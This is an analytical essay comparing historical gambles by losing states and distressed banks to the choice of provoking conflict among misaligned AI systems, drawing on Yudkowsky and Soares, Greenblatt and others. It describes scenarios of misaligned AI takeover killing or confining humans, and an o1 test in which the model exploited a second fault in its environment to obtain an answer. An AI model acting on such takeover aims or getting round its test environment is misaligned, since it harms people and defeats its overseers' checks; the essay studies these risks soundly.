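The safe course may also have been better than Germany's leaders believed. Nine weeks after they chose unrestricted submarine warfare, the Russian tsar abdicated, and a year later Russia made peace on German terms. Nobody knows how the war would have ended if Germany had waited and the United States had stayed out. But in January the leaders had assumed that their enemies would stay united and that Germany could not last beyond the year, and they were wrong about both. They were nearly certain how the war would go without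 the gamble, and by taking it they gave up the chance that their prospects would improve without it.

Goemans and Fey acknowledge that one case cannot replace a test on many wars, and that they deliberately chose a decisive one. They give strong evidence that Germany's leaders knew they were losing and took a gamble they knew could make things worse. Their evidence on motive is weaker. Ludendorff hoped for "a sensible peace", and Zimmermann said he would reject the submarines if anyone could show him another way to a reasonable peace. Patriots who did not fear for their own positions might have said the same. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg's job was certainly in danger, but from the generals, and a member of parliament wrote in his diary that the chancellor's days were numbered unless he yielded. He yielded, but the generals still forced him out in July. Hindenburg, who had pressed for the gamble,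 became president of Germany in 1925.

Goemans and Fey also consider two other explanations for the submarines: Germany was signalling resolve, or its leaders feared that their enemies would break any peace. They reject the first because Germany had already sent that signal twice. They doubt the second because Germany's demands of December 1916 were mostly for land, money and raw materials with which to reward the public. Germany was even willing to restore Belgium on conditions, although doing so would have made a future attack from the west harder to resist. This is a reasonable case that neither was the main explanation, though either could be part of it.

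### Japan in 1941

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japan's assets. With British and Dutch support, the freeze became an economic blockade that cut off the oil Japan needed. Morton recounts in *Japan's Decision for War* that the head of the government's planning board expected the blockade to cause a collapse within two years. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war, and doubted that Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. At that point he advised abandoning the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with the United States.

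By September Nagano was making the case for war. On the 5th the emperor asked General Hajime Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, how long a war with the United States would last. Sugiyama said the army could finish its operations in the South Pacific in about three months. The emperor reminded him that he had once promised to settle the war in China in a month, and it had now lasted four years. If China was large, the emperor said, the Pacific was boundless. Nagano came to Sugiyama's aid, saying that Japan was like a seriously ill patient who would gradually decline without an operation. An operation might be extremely dangerous but would offer some hope of saving his life. This account comes from the memoirs of Prince Fumimaro Konoye, then prime minister, published in the *Hearings* of the U.S. Congress Joint Committee on the Pearl Harbor Attack. Konoye wanted to show that he had worked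 for peace, so his version of the generals and admirals may be unkind to them.

Nagano gave much the same reasoning, without the medical comparison, at a conference before the emperor the next day (*Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*). He said that oil and other stocks were shrinking every day, and that American forces were growing so fast that Japan would find it difficult to oppose them by the second half of 1942. Yet he admitted that Japan could not subdue the enemy by invasion or break his will to fight, and that a long war was what it least wanted. The best he could offer was a quick seizure of the oil and bases of Southeast Asia, after which the result would depend on Japan's total strength and on how the world situation developed. Morton writes that the plan was to fight a war of limited objectives and then negotiate a favourable settlement.

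Japan's leaders had other options. Konoye urged the war minister, Hideki Tojo, to yield for a time to the American demand that Japan withdraw its troops from China. Tojo refused, and soon replaced him as prime minister. In late November Konoye asked why Japan could not carry on without either trade or war, and Tojo answered that this would end in "gradual impoverishment". The gambles of war seemed better to most Japanese leaders than a disgraceful peace, according to *The Decision for War*, a chapter of the United States Army's official history, and on 1 December they chose war.

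Impoverishment was a bad prospect, but the burned cities, two atomic bombs and foreign occupation that the war brought were much worse. Withdrawal from China would have been humiliating, and Japan's leaders treated it as hardly better than ruin. Nagano's patient would have been right to accept the operation if the only alternative was death, but Japan's alternative was to give up a conquest. Someone who sets *s* at zero without asking what life under a unified AI order would be like makes the same error.

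Japan's gamble also reduced its chance of a favourable settlement, which was its best hope and required an enemy willing to negotiate. Weisiger (2013) argues in *Logics of War* that a declining power often attacks because it fears a rising rival's future intentions. If the rival never had those intentions, its leaders may conclude that the attacker is aggressive by nature and would break any agreement, and so refuse to deal with its government. The Allies did demand Japan's unconditional surrender, though not necessarily for this reason. People who tried to set AI systems against each other would run a similar risk, because the winning system might have been willing to ignore them before the attempt but not afterwards.

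Goemans and Fey suggest that the mechanism they found in Germany may also explain Pearl Harbor, but they did not trace it there. Fear of losing office is a less obvious motive in the Japanese records, where the arguments are mainly about the country's decline. Weisiger's account of a power that fights now because it expects to be weaker later fits Nagano's reasoning closely. This account is also closer to the situation of people who watch AI systems improve each year, because it does not require a leader whose interests differ from the public's.

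The leaders who gambled met different fates. Konoye killed himself in December 1945, when he faced arrest as a suspected war criminal. Nagano died in 1947 during his trial, and the Allies hanged Tojo in 1948. The emperor kept his throne. He had agreed to the war and later called for its end, partly, in Weisiger's view, to preserve the imperial house.

### Evidence from many wars

Hein Goemans had already argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that some kinds of government are more prone to this gamble. As Weisiger summarises the argument, leaders of full democracies expect to lose office after a defeat, but the law protects them from anything worse. Autocrats would face exile, prison or death if they fell, but they are usually secure enough to survive a lost war. Leaders of partial democracies may well lose office after a defeat, and the law won't protect them afterwards. They therefore have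 the most reason to refuse a settlement and hope for an unlikely victory. The flat part of a leader's payoff thus depends on the political system. Where a narrow defeat means retirement and a crushing one means execution, a losing leader has a good reason to stop early.

Evidence on who starts wars gives less support to the idea that insecure leaders seek conflict. Weisiger reports that Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found leaders with a secure hold on power much more likely to start conflicts, and that American presidents have been less likely to do so as elections approach. Chiozza and Goemans's book *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) partly reconciles the idea with this evidence. Leaders who expect to leave office peacefully, for example by losing an election, have little to gain from a war and much to lose, while those who fear a coup or a revolution have little to lose. These findings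 concern the start of conflicts, however, and a leader who would never start a war to save his job might still prolong a losing one.

Weisiger doubts that selfish leaders can explain the worst wars. He sorts wars between states over the past two centuries by whether they lasted more than a year and by intensity, the rate at which soldiers died.

| Kind of war | Examples | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths |
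|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | Falklands, Kosovo | 43% | 2% |
| Short, high intensity | Russo-Finnish, Persian Gulf | 29% | 3% |
| Long, low intensity | Vietnam, Franco-Turkish | 18% | 9% |
| Long, high intensity | World wars, Iran-Iraq | 10% | 86% |

Weisiger argues that a leader can keep an unwanted war going only while the public does not know how badly it is going. Heavy fighting soon reveals this, and then soldiers refuse to fight, legislators withhold money or a rival takes over. Wars that leaders prolong for their own benefit can therefore be long or intense, but not both. Weisiger finds that wars that are both come mainly from fears about shifting power, because a side fighting to prevent its own decline rarely settles until it has succeeded or lost.

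That is a serious challenge to Goemans and Fey, whose main example belongs in the last row of the table. But Weisiger's limit on leaders assumes that a public that learns the truth can act on it. In Goemans and Fey's model, the public already knows the truth but judges the leader only after the war. Germany was closer to that model. Ludendorff lost his command only in October 1918, when the army was already beaten, and Hindenburg kept his beyond the armistice. Both explanations may also be partly right, since fear of decline may make a war large while fear of punishment may determine who refuses to end it.

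Statistics can only roughly separate gambling for resurrection from overoptimism, because motives do not appear in the data. Weisiger acknowledges that there is no direct quantitative measure of whether overoptimism drove a given war, so he relies on indirect signs, and the same difficulty applies to gambling for resurrection. A leader who fights on may be protecting his office or may believe that he can still win, and either motive lengthens the war. Because the length of a war cannot rule out optimism, the German records are valuable for doing so.

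### A losing king who was saved

Germany and Japan are a poor guide to how often the gamble succeeds, because their gambles are famous partly for ending in disaster. The best-known success is that of Frederick the Great of Prussia. By the end of 1761 he had been at war with Austria, Russia and France for more than five years, had lost important fortresses, and expected ruin. Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762, and her successor, Peter III, who admired Frederick, made peace with him within months. Austria could not win without Russia, and Frederick came out of the war in 1763 with his territory intact. When Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, Joseph Goebbels told Hitler that the miracle that had saved Frederick was happening again. The alliance against Germany held, and Hitler killed himself eighteen days after Roosevelt's death.

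A split among stronger enemies saved Frederick, and the gambler on AI conflict hopes for the same. But Frederick did not cause the split and could not have planned on it. He benefited because he still had an army and a state when it came, which gave the new tsar a reason to make peace with him. Germany in 1917 instead brought the United States into the war against it, just before Russia collapsed. Holding out in case enemies fall out and taking a drastic step to change the odds are both ways of refusing defeat, but only the drastic step used up what the losing side had left. For people facing misaligned AI, the record favours staying alive and keeping some means of acting over starting a war between AI systems, as long as a unified AI order would leave them that choice.

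## Do failing banks gamble, and which of them recover?

Economists can check how the typical troubled bank behaves because far more banks get into trouble than governments lose wars, and banks must file accounts every quarter whether or not they gamble. In the United States, the typical troubled bank has become more careful, contrary to what the simplest theory of bank owners' incentives predicts.

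### Who pays for the bet

Suppose a bank has assets of 98 and owes insured depositors 100. It can keep those assets or take a 50-50 bet that leaves it with either 110 or 80.

| | Hold | Bet wins | Bet loses | Average of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 98 | 110 | 80 | 95 |
| Shareholders receive | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Deposit insurer pays | 2 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The bet lowers expected assets from 98 to 95, but it gives shareholders an expected 5 where holding gives them nothing. It also raises the insurer's expected loss from 2 to 10. Of that extra 8, 5 goes to shareholders and the other 3 is the fall in expected assets.

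This result depends on limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose no more than they have put into a company. If they had to make good every shortfall themselves, they would lose 2 by holding and 5 on average by betting (a gain of 10 or a loss of 20), so they would hold. Deposit insurance removes another check, because depositors get their 100 either way and have no reason to withdraw their money or demand more interest when the bank takes risks. The economist Robert Merton showed in 1977 that deposit insurance is in effect an option to sell the bank's assets to the insurer for the amount the bank owes. Like other options, it is worth more when the value of the assets varies more.

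The temptation to gamble starts well before insolvency. Suppose a bank with assets of 105 and debts of 100 can take a similar bet, which costs 3 on average and swings 15 either way. Holding leaves shareholders with 5, while betting gives them an even chance of 17 or nothing, which averages 8.5. They would refuse the bet only if assets were above 112, because they would then have enough of their own money at risk. A rule that made every such bank keep more than 12 in capital (assets minus debts, also called equity) would remove the temptation.

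Getting an insolvent bank up to that level is harder, because its owners would not put in the money voluntarily. The owners of the bank with 98 would have to pay in 14 to reach 112, but their stake would then be worth only 12, because the first 2 would cover a loss that otherwise falls on the insurer. They would also give up a bet worth 5 to them.

Owners may also avoid gambling because they want to keep the bank's licence. If the bank with 105 expects future profits worth 10 as long as it stays open, holding is worth 15 to its owners and betting only 13.5. Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 2000 that capital requirements can weaken this incentive. The requirements discourage gambling by putting the owners' money at risk, but they also make banks less profitable, which lowers the value of the licence.

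How the licence affects an insolvent bank depends on what happens if the bank plays safe. If the supervisor will immediately close the bank with 98, a licence worth 10 makes the bet *more* attractive, because the bank can keep the licence only by winning. If playing safe would save the licence four times in five, and the licence is worth 20, playing safe is worth 16 and the bet is worth 15. Being spared under a unified AI order is like the licence, in that it is a reason for caution only to the extent that caution is likely to preserve it.

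### What distressed American banks did

*Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) uses the quarterly accounts of 15,915 American commercial banks in 1985–1994 and 8,131 in 2005–2014. The first period includes the savings and loan crisis, in which many specialised mortgage lenders collapsed, and the second includes the global financial crisis.

A bank counted as distressed if its ratio of equity to assets and its Z-score were both in the bottom tenth for its period. The Z-score is the bank's average return on assets plus its equity ratio, divided by the standard deviation of its returns over four quarters. It shows roughly how many standard deviations of losses would use up the bank's equity. About 4% of the quarterly observations in the first period and 3% in the second met both conditions. About 2% of all banks failed within three years, and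 distress raised the chance of failure by 18 percentage points in the first period and 19 in the second.

In the year after a distressed quarter, banks raised their equity ratios by about 0.80 percentage points in the first period and 0.55 in the second. The smaller increase in the second period seems to come from the financial crisis. For 2005–2014, the estimated increase is about 0.8 points outside the crisis, but only about 0.3 points during it for banks that got no money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the government's 2008 rescue fund. Distressed banks that got this money raised their ratios by about 0.8 points even during the crisis. These are large changes for banks whose equity averaged about 4% of assets in the first period and 6% in the second.

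The banks made these gains despite losing about 7% of their equity every quarter. Compared with other banks in the same quarter, those in the first period cut their assets by about 8%, their lending by 9%, their staff by 7% and their dividends by about a quarter. The cuts in the second period were similar or larger. Deposits and the interest rates paid on them both fell, whereas a bank that wanted to gamble would have offered more interest to bring in money. Z-scores rose and earnings became steadier.

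The three economists rewrote the paper as *Distressed Banks, Debt Overhang, and Regulation* (2019) and again as *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (2020), and the main result held. In the 2020 version, they also found that loans to the banks' own executives fell, which counts against one way of hiding extra risk, and that most of the new equity came from the distressed banks' parent companies. This limits the comparison with humanity, because many of these banks had a richer owner who thought they were worth saving, and humanity does not.

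The improvement in Z-scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bank that counts as distressed after a year of erratic earnings will usually look steadier a year later even if it changes nothing. Branch closures and dividend cuts are stronger evidence because they are deliberate. The reduction in debt looked even larger when Ben-David and colleagues compared each bank with its own previous five years, which they could do only for the second period.

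Survivorship bias is another worry, since a bank that gambles and fails drops out of the data. The 2020 version checks this by looking at distressed banks that later failed. They too cut lending, staff and dividends, and their equity ratios fell because they took heavy losses and did not raise new money to cover them. The one remaining sign of gambling is that, in the first period, the banks that went on to fail were paying higher deposit rates than distressed banks that survived.

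These results describe the average distressed bank, and Ben-David and colleagues think it likely that some did gamble. Most of the banks in their sample were still solvent on paper, and roughly four in five did not fail within three years. They were in about the same position as the bank with 105 in the example above, which has a reason to gamble if its owners care only about the value of their shares. Ben-David and colleagues suggest that these banks generally held back because customers and trading partners would desert a bank that was visibly gambling, and because its managers would damage their reputations. Managers usually choose the loans, and the limited liability that protects shareholders does not protect managers' careers. A wartime leader who expects to lose office after any defeat has no such reason to be careful.

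So the study is good evidence that banks with something left to lose usually try to keep it, but weaker evidence about banks that are already insolvent but still open, which is the case the theory was built for. The sample consists of commercial banks, so it mostly leaves out the savings and loan associations that made the theory famous. According to a 1997 account by George Benston and George Kaufman, insolvent savings and loans offered depositors above-market interest and lent the money out at below-market rates.

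### How much does regulation explain?

Congress responded to the savings and loan crisis with a 1991 law that requires supervisors to step in as a bank's capital falls, before its losses reach the deposit insurer. Under this rule, called prompt corrective action, an undercapitalised bank may not pay dividends or take brokered deposits (money that middlemen place with whichever bank suits their clients), and must have a plan to restore its capital.

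The example shows why supervisors have to restrict what weak banks do while they are open, as well as close them early. If a supervisor shut every bank whose assets fell to 102, the insurer would lose nothing on banks that declined slowly. But a bank with 105 would still want to take the bet, and a loss would cut its assets straight to 87.

On average, distressed banks did not gamble before the 1991 law introduced prompt corrective action, so that rule is probably not the main reason they behaved carefully. Ben-David and colleagues also got the same result when they excluded banks constrained by the rule from the later sample. But a bank just above the limit may cut its risks to avoid crossing it, so this test is not conclusive. The year-by-year figures suggest that the law had some effect: after 1991, distressed banks raised their equity ratios by over 50% more than they had before. That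 improvement had disappeared by 2005–2014, although the rule was still in force, and nobody has explained why. Distressed banks also did not clearly change their behaviour after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened bank regulation again.

Even before 1991, supervisors could order a bank to stop paying dividends, and they could take it over. The comparison is therefore between two degrees of supervision and can't show what unsupervised banks would do. I would put more weight on the banks' own reasons for caution than on any single law, though this is only my interpretation.

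### Banks that may have gambled

Iceland is the clearest case. Baldursson and Portes document that after markets seized up in August 2007, the country's banks refinanced loans to their own owners and other big borrowers. In at least one bank, shareholders who had become its largest borrowers defaulted and then offered the bank's own shares as security, which would be worthless when the bank needed them. This lending is partly a gamble and partly a way for owners to take money out before the bank fails. Insiders who expect a collapse may prefer to take money out even when they see no chance of recovery.

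Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen (2012) found more generally that listed American banks whose share prices had slumped tended to make their assets riskier. Ben-David and colleagues object that this study does not directly compare distressed banks with others. But their own result is weakest when they, too, use market prices, defining distress by the market value of a bank's shares instead of the equity in its accounts. By that measure, distressed banks no longer reduced their debt by a statistically significant amount. Share prices can reflect losses that the accounts do not yet show, so this measure may better identify the banks with nothing left to lose. However, it also labels a large fraction of all listed banks as distressed during a crisis, which blurs the comparison.

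The most recent American evidence comes from 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply. A bank that holds long-term bonds loses money when rates rise, because new bonds pay more than the old ones. It can insure against this with an interest rate swap, in which it pays a fixed rate and receives one that moves with the market. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks*, found that more than three quarters of the banks that reported on swaps made no material use of them.

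Some banks then dropped their hedges against rising interest rates. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 and only 0.4% a year later. A further one-percentage-point rise in rates would have cost it about 3.7% of the value of its assets with the hedges and about 5.6% without them. Its shareholders would have kept the gain if rates had fallen, but much of the loss fell on others when rates rose. Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits also cut their hedges more than other banks.

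This looks like gambling for resurrection, but the same economists have become more cautious about saying so. The paper that replaced their earlier one, *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024), by Granja, Jiang and colleagues, drops the phrase from its title, and in the June 2025 revision they only "speculate" that some vulnerable banks were gambling. Selling a hedge that has gained value also lets a bank report a profit immediately, and some managers may have expected rates to fall. Hedges covered only about 6% of American banking assets to begin with, and most of the losses came from risks that banks had taken while they were healthy.

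Weak banks could also keep losses out of their accounts. Accounting rules let a bank record a bond at its original cost if the bank declares that it will hold the bond until it matures. During 2021 and 2022 banks moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into this category, which Granja and colleagues estimate kept about $175 billion of losses out of their accounts. Fragile banks were the most likely to do this. About 1% of banks with few uninsured deposits did so, compared with over 10% of banks that relied on uninsured deposits for more than half of their funding. Hiding losses lets a bank continue an existing bet without taking a new one, and delays the point at which a supervisor might end it.

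A thousand unrelated bad loans, like many small bets at roulette, are almost sure to lose money overall. But loans to a handful of owners, or a large holding of bonds that all depend on interest rates, can still pay off together.

### Which banks recovered

Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap (2017), in *Which Banks Recover From Large Adverse Shocks?*, followed 120 Italian banks whose return on assets at least halved between 1989 and 2001 and fell into the bottom quarter of the industry. They counted a bank as recovered if, within about three years, it climbed out of the bottom quarter and then regained its old rank. Forty-one banks passed that test, and 31 passed a stricter one that required a return to the old level of profit.

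Luck and location affected which banks recovered, and those in the poorer south were much less likely to recover than those in the north-east. The size of the initial loss, costs and capital mattered less than one might expect. The main difference that banks could control was in their lending. Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap separated the part of each bank's default rate due to its region and mix of industries from the part due to its choice of borrowers. Moving from the safer to the riskier end of the usual range for the part due to borrowers cut the estimated chance of recovery from 48% to 34%. The banks that did not recover had been more profitable than the others in the year before the collapse, as one would expect if they had been making riskier loans that paid well in good times.

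Loan records for some 46,000 pairings of a bank and a business borrower show that the recovering banks cut credit to their riskiest borrowers by more than 13% a year, while the other banks cut it by about 4%. The banks that failed to recover increased their lending by nearly 5% a year to borrowers that had already defaulted on a loan from another bank, while the recovering banks held theirs roughly flat.

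Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap then looked for likely gamblers among the banks with the least to lose, the 29 that had both low capital and many defaults when profits collapsed. Five of them (17%) recovered, compared with 40% of the rest. The 29 kept credit to their riskiest borrowers about level while other banks were cutting it by 10% a year. Among banks with high capital and few defaults, 55% recovered, compared with 27% of all other banks.

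The likely gamblers started out in worse shape, which is how Bonaccorsi di Patti and Kashyap identified them, and they might have done no better by being careful. So the study doesn't show that gambling cut the chance of recovery from 40% to 17%. The two economists do not claim to have shown cause and effect, and they can't rule out that some of these banks were just badly run. To decide whether to gamble, one would want to know how often banks in equally bad shape recovered after cutting their risks, and the study doesn't have that figure.

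A bank's loans can also get worse because of what its customers do. Carletti, De Marco and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate Runs and Credit Reallocation*, studied the failure of several Italian regional banks in 2017. As signs of trouble appeared, sound firms moved their borrowing to healthier banks, and risky firms drew on the credit lines they already had. The failing banks ended up with worse loans without having decided to gamble. Something similar happened in the earlier Italian sample, where firms heading for default borrowed more from both recovering and non-recovering banks. But the recovering banks cut their weakest customers' credit limits more sharply, and that was the banks' decision, not their customers'.

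The Italian banks that recovered mostly did so by reducing the exposures that were hurting them. For people worried about AI, the closest equivalent would be to withdraw resources and authority from the systems they trust least, which they can do only while they still control those systems. The Italian banks also had time, and none of the 120 failed outright. Within three years 27 had merged into other banks, but the rest were still operating, many with poor profits. A bank that played safe and did not recover could therefore expect a few years of poor profits or a new owner. People who play safe against misaligned AI may not get such a mild outcome, so how far the banks' example applies to them depends on how a unified AI order would treat them.

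## How bad would a unified misaligned AI order be?

The case for gambling on AI conflict holds only if a unified AI order would leave people with almost nothing to lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guesses that about half the people now alive would survive a takeover by misaligned AI. Both sides think that sparing people would take almost none of such an AI's resources, and they disagree mainly about whether it would have any reason to do so.

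### Why a unified order might kill everyone

Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on its training tasks, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will aim for in new situations. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025), a critical review, explains Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who survived and had children, but it also produced people who crave ice cream. Training that rewards helpfulness could likewise produce a system that aims at something its makers never had in mind. A system can have aims in this sense without feeling anything, as a chess program does when it defends its pieces and sets traps.

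A misaligned AI system that had all the power would not need to hate people to kill them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Resources for Chapter 5*, on their book's website, that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so almost no goal would give an AI a reason to keep them. People also take up land, energy and matter that the AI could use for something else. According to The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, the ways people die in the book include the AI turning all organic matter into computing equipment, boiling the oceans dry by using them as coolant, and surrounding the sun with energy collectors that leave Earth in the dark.

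Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers the common argument that the solar system is big enough for everyone. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's light, so an AI that enclosed the sun would lose that share of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could afford to give $77 to any stranger who asked, but he would need a reason to do it, and an AI would likewise need a reason to spare Earth.

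Trade probably would not give an AI order enough reason to leave people the resources they live on. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 buns, the totals fall to 25 and 45. But this calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep their country, and Freedonia might gain more by taking the land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work no longer always paid for their hay. Similarly, an AI order could probably make more with Earth's sunlight itself than people could make for it.

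An AI might have modest aims, use a little energy and stop, but Yudkowsky replies that a company that built such an AI would count it as a failure and build a more driven one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point in *AI Survival Stories* about an AI that left Earth and bothered nobody. Yudkowsky also cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into another program, which had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a second fault, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy hand over the answer. This is reasonable evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weak evidence that a future system would want all of the sun's output.

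Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to be certain that everyone would die. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they compare the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to a shout at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might still save the friend, but nobody would mention that in the warning.

### Why an AI might spare people

Greenblatt makes the opposing case in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He agrees that an AI with total power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing them all, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But he estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth. If people were kept only as computer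 emulations of their brains, the reduction might be nearer a trillionth. A very faint preference for human survival could therefore be enough for the AI to keep people alive.

Greenblatt suggests two sources for such a preference. The AI might have some concern for people among its many goals. Or other powerful beings who care about people, such as aliens the AI meets later, might offer it something in return for preserving humans. He also includes "acausal trade", a speculative kind of bargain in which parties who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive at 85%, and the chance that something stops a slight motive from working at about 20%. Together these give about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough.

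One reader accepted the structure of this argument but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with that figure lowers the 70% to about 10%. Most of the disagreement about survival is about this number, and the evidence for any particular value is poor. Greenblatt writes that he ran out of time to defend his estimate.

In a question-and-answer session for the Bankless podcast, Yudkowsky agreed that a tiny amount of care would be enough, but added that instilling a little care is about as hard as instilling complete care. Similarly, a computer that runs Windows 11 for only a tiny fraction of the time still needs somebody to write all of Windows 11. The comparison works if engineers have to instill concern for people on purpose, but less well if concern can arise by accident, as many minor human concerns seem to have done.

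However, an AI's accidental concern for humans might be the wrong kind. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one small preference among millions would not operate separately from the others. People who want to preserve nature might still remove its most agonising parasites if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve people might also change them first.

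Caution could also keep people alive for a while. Chip factories, power stations and mines now depend on human workers. The research group AI Impacts points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its whole supply chain would risk destroying itself. An AI might also want human allies during a takeover. These motives would fade as machines took over the work, but until then people could bargain by offering or withholding their help, which slightly raises *r*<sub>U</sub>.

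Greenblatt also describes how a slight motive to protect people could fail. An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a month's delay. Another might never get round to protecting people, just as large organisations neglect small tasks that are nobody's priority. Or several AIs might be racing to expand and unable to agree on restraint. Any AI that slowed down to protect people would then lose much of its share, even though the AIs as a group would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay.

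The race is a serious problem for the gamble. A unified order has by definition settled its internal rivalries, whereas AI conflict would make them as intense as possible. People's best hope of being spared is that the AIs would give up little by sparing them, which would stop being true in a war. Greenblatt also expects more deaths if there are many rogue AIs before the takeover, because it is more likely that at least one would gain from something like a pandemic. A war could still raise the chance of recovery, but anyone who counts on the AIs' mild goodwill should expect *a*<sub>C</sub> to be well below *a*<sub>U</sub>.

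### How many people would die?

Greenblatt puts the chance that an AI takeover causes extinction at 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so about half of everyone alive would die on average. He counts people as dead if the AI rewires their minds without consent in a way they would consider as bad as death, and he counts extinction only if everyone dies within 300 years because of the takeover. He gives industrial expansion a 15% chance of causing extinction and expects it to kill about 30% of people on average. The possibility that the AI actively wants people dead, or altered beyond recognition, adds perhaps 4 points to the risk of extinction. The takeover itself might kill about a quarter of people, with a 5% chance of killing everyone, because a weak AI would find it harder to win without killing.

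He describes these notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, so his estimates shouldn't be read as precise to two digits. He also means them to cover any misaligned takeover, including one that leaves several AIs in an uncontrolled race. His estimated chance of survival should be somewhat higher for a unified order alone.

The totals of 25% and 50% measure different things, and whether the gamble is worth taking can depend on which one a person cares about. Suppose that recovery under a unified order is impossible and that *s* is 0.1. For someone who wants humanity to last, *a*<sub>U</sub> is 75% and the unified order is worth 0.075. For someone who mainly wants their own family to live, *a*<sub>U</sub> is 50% and it is worth 0.05. AI conflict was worth 0.065 in the earlier break-even example, so the first person would refuse the war and the second seems to have a reason to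 accept it. That reason is weak, because even a war that humanity survived would kill many people, so the family's chances under conflict would be lower than the example assumes.

A death toll near the 50% average may also be unlikely. People who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, and an AI that had to fight them might decide to kill everyone. The death toll might then be either fairly low or nearly total.

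### What would survival be worth?

Yudkowsky and Soares's second answer to the hope of being spared is that people might hate the life that followed. An AI could hold humanity for ever to the values of the 2020s, or nudge its development towards the AI's own odd preferences. It could grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It could also keep people only as a record, with their brains preserved or their atoms mapped in a file (*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*). They offer these as illustrations and expect an AI to kill everyone before any of them could happen. In the break-even test, they think *a*<sub>U</sub> is close to zero, and that *s* would be low even if it were not.

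Cappelen and his co-authors describe gentler versions. People might live in something like a wildlife refuge, or AIs might take over the government and otherwise leave people alone. Some people might come to worship the AIs. Cappelen and his co-authors point out that religious people today do not think it a nightmare to serve a god whose actions they cannot understand. People might also escape to Mars or to a planet that AIs did not want.

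In 1970, a magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. A pet may be comfortable, but only as long as its owner stays kind. People who care a great deal about not living at somebody else's mercy will therefore give a low *s* even to a pleasant captivity.

*s* is also an average over lives that could be very different. Suppose that three-quarters of the futures in which an AI spares people are worth 0.4, and the other quarter are as bad as recovery is good, so they are worth −1. Then *s* is 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. In the earlier example, conflict was the better choice for anyone whose *s* was below 0.16. So a one-in-four chance of horrible captivity would lower *s* from 0.4 to 0.05 and make conflict the better choice. This assumes that people spared in a war would face the same mixture of lives. If war made horrible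 captivity more common, the argument would weaken or reverse.

### How the answer moves

The table uses the break-even example's figures for AI conflict, a 5% chance of recovery and a 15% chance that people are spared, with *s* set at 0.1. Conflict is therefore always worth 0.065. Only the prospects under a unified order vary, and each cell gives the value of that order and the better choice.

| Chance of recovery, *r*<sub>U</sub> | *a*<sub>U</sub> = 5% | *a*<sub>U</sub> = 40% | *a*<sub>U</sub> = 80% |
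|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.005, conflict | 0.040, conflict | 0.080, unified order |
| 1% | 0.015, conflict | 0.050, conflict | 0.090, unified order |
| 10% | 0.105, unified order | 0.140, unified order | 0.180, unified order |

In the top row, conflict is the better choice only while *a*<sub>U</sub> is below 65%. Greenblatt's 75% chance that humanity survives is above that threshold, and the chance implied by his sceptical reader's figures is far below it. Yudkowsky and Soares would be in the first column, where conflict is clearly better unless people have some real chance of recovery. But at this value of *s*, one point of *r*<sub>U</sub> counts for as much as ten points of *a*<sub>U</sub>. If the chance of recovery without a war is above 6.5%, conflict is the worse choice even for someone who is sure that every other outcome is extinction.

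A 10% chance of recovery looks optimistic once a unified order is in place, since Greenblatt defines takeover as the AIs holding effectively all power. It is much more plausible before the takeover, which is probably the only time when people could start a war between AI systems.

### Is a unified order really the default?

Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of doom from four ways humanity could survive. Science might fail to produce extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If somebody does build it, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals do. Doom requires all four to fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have already failed.

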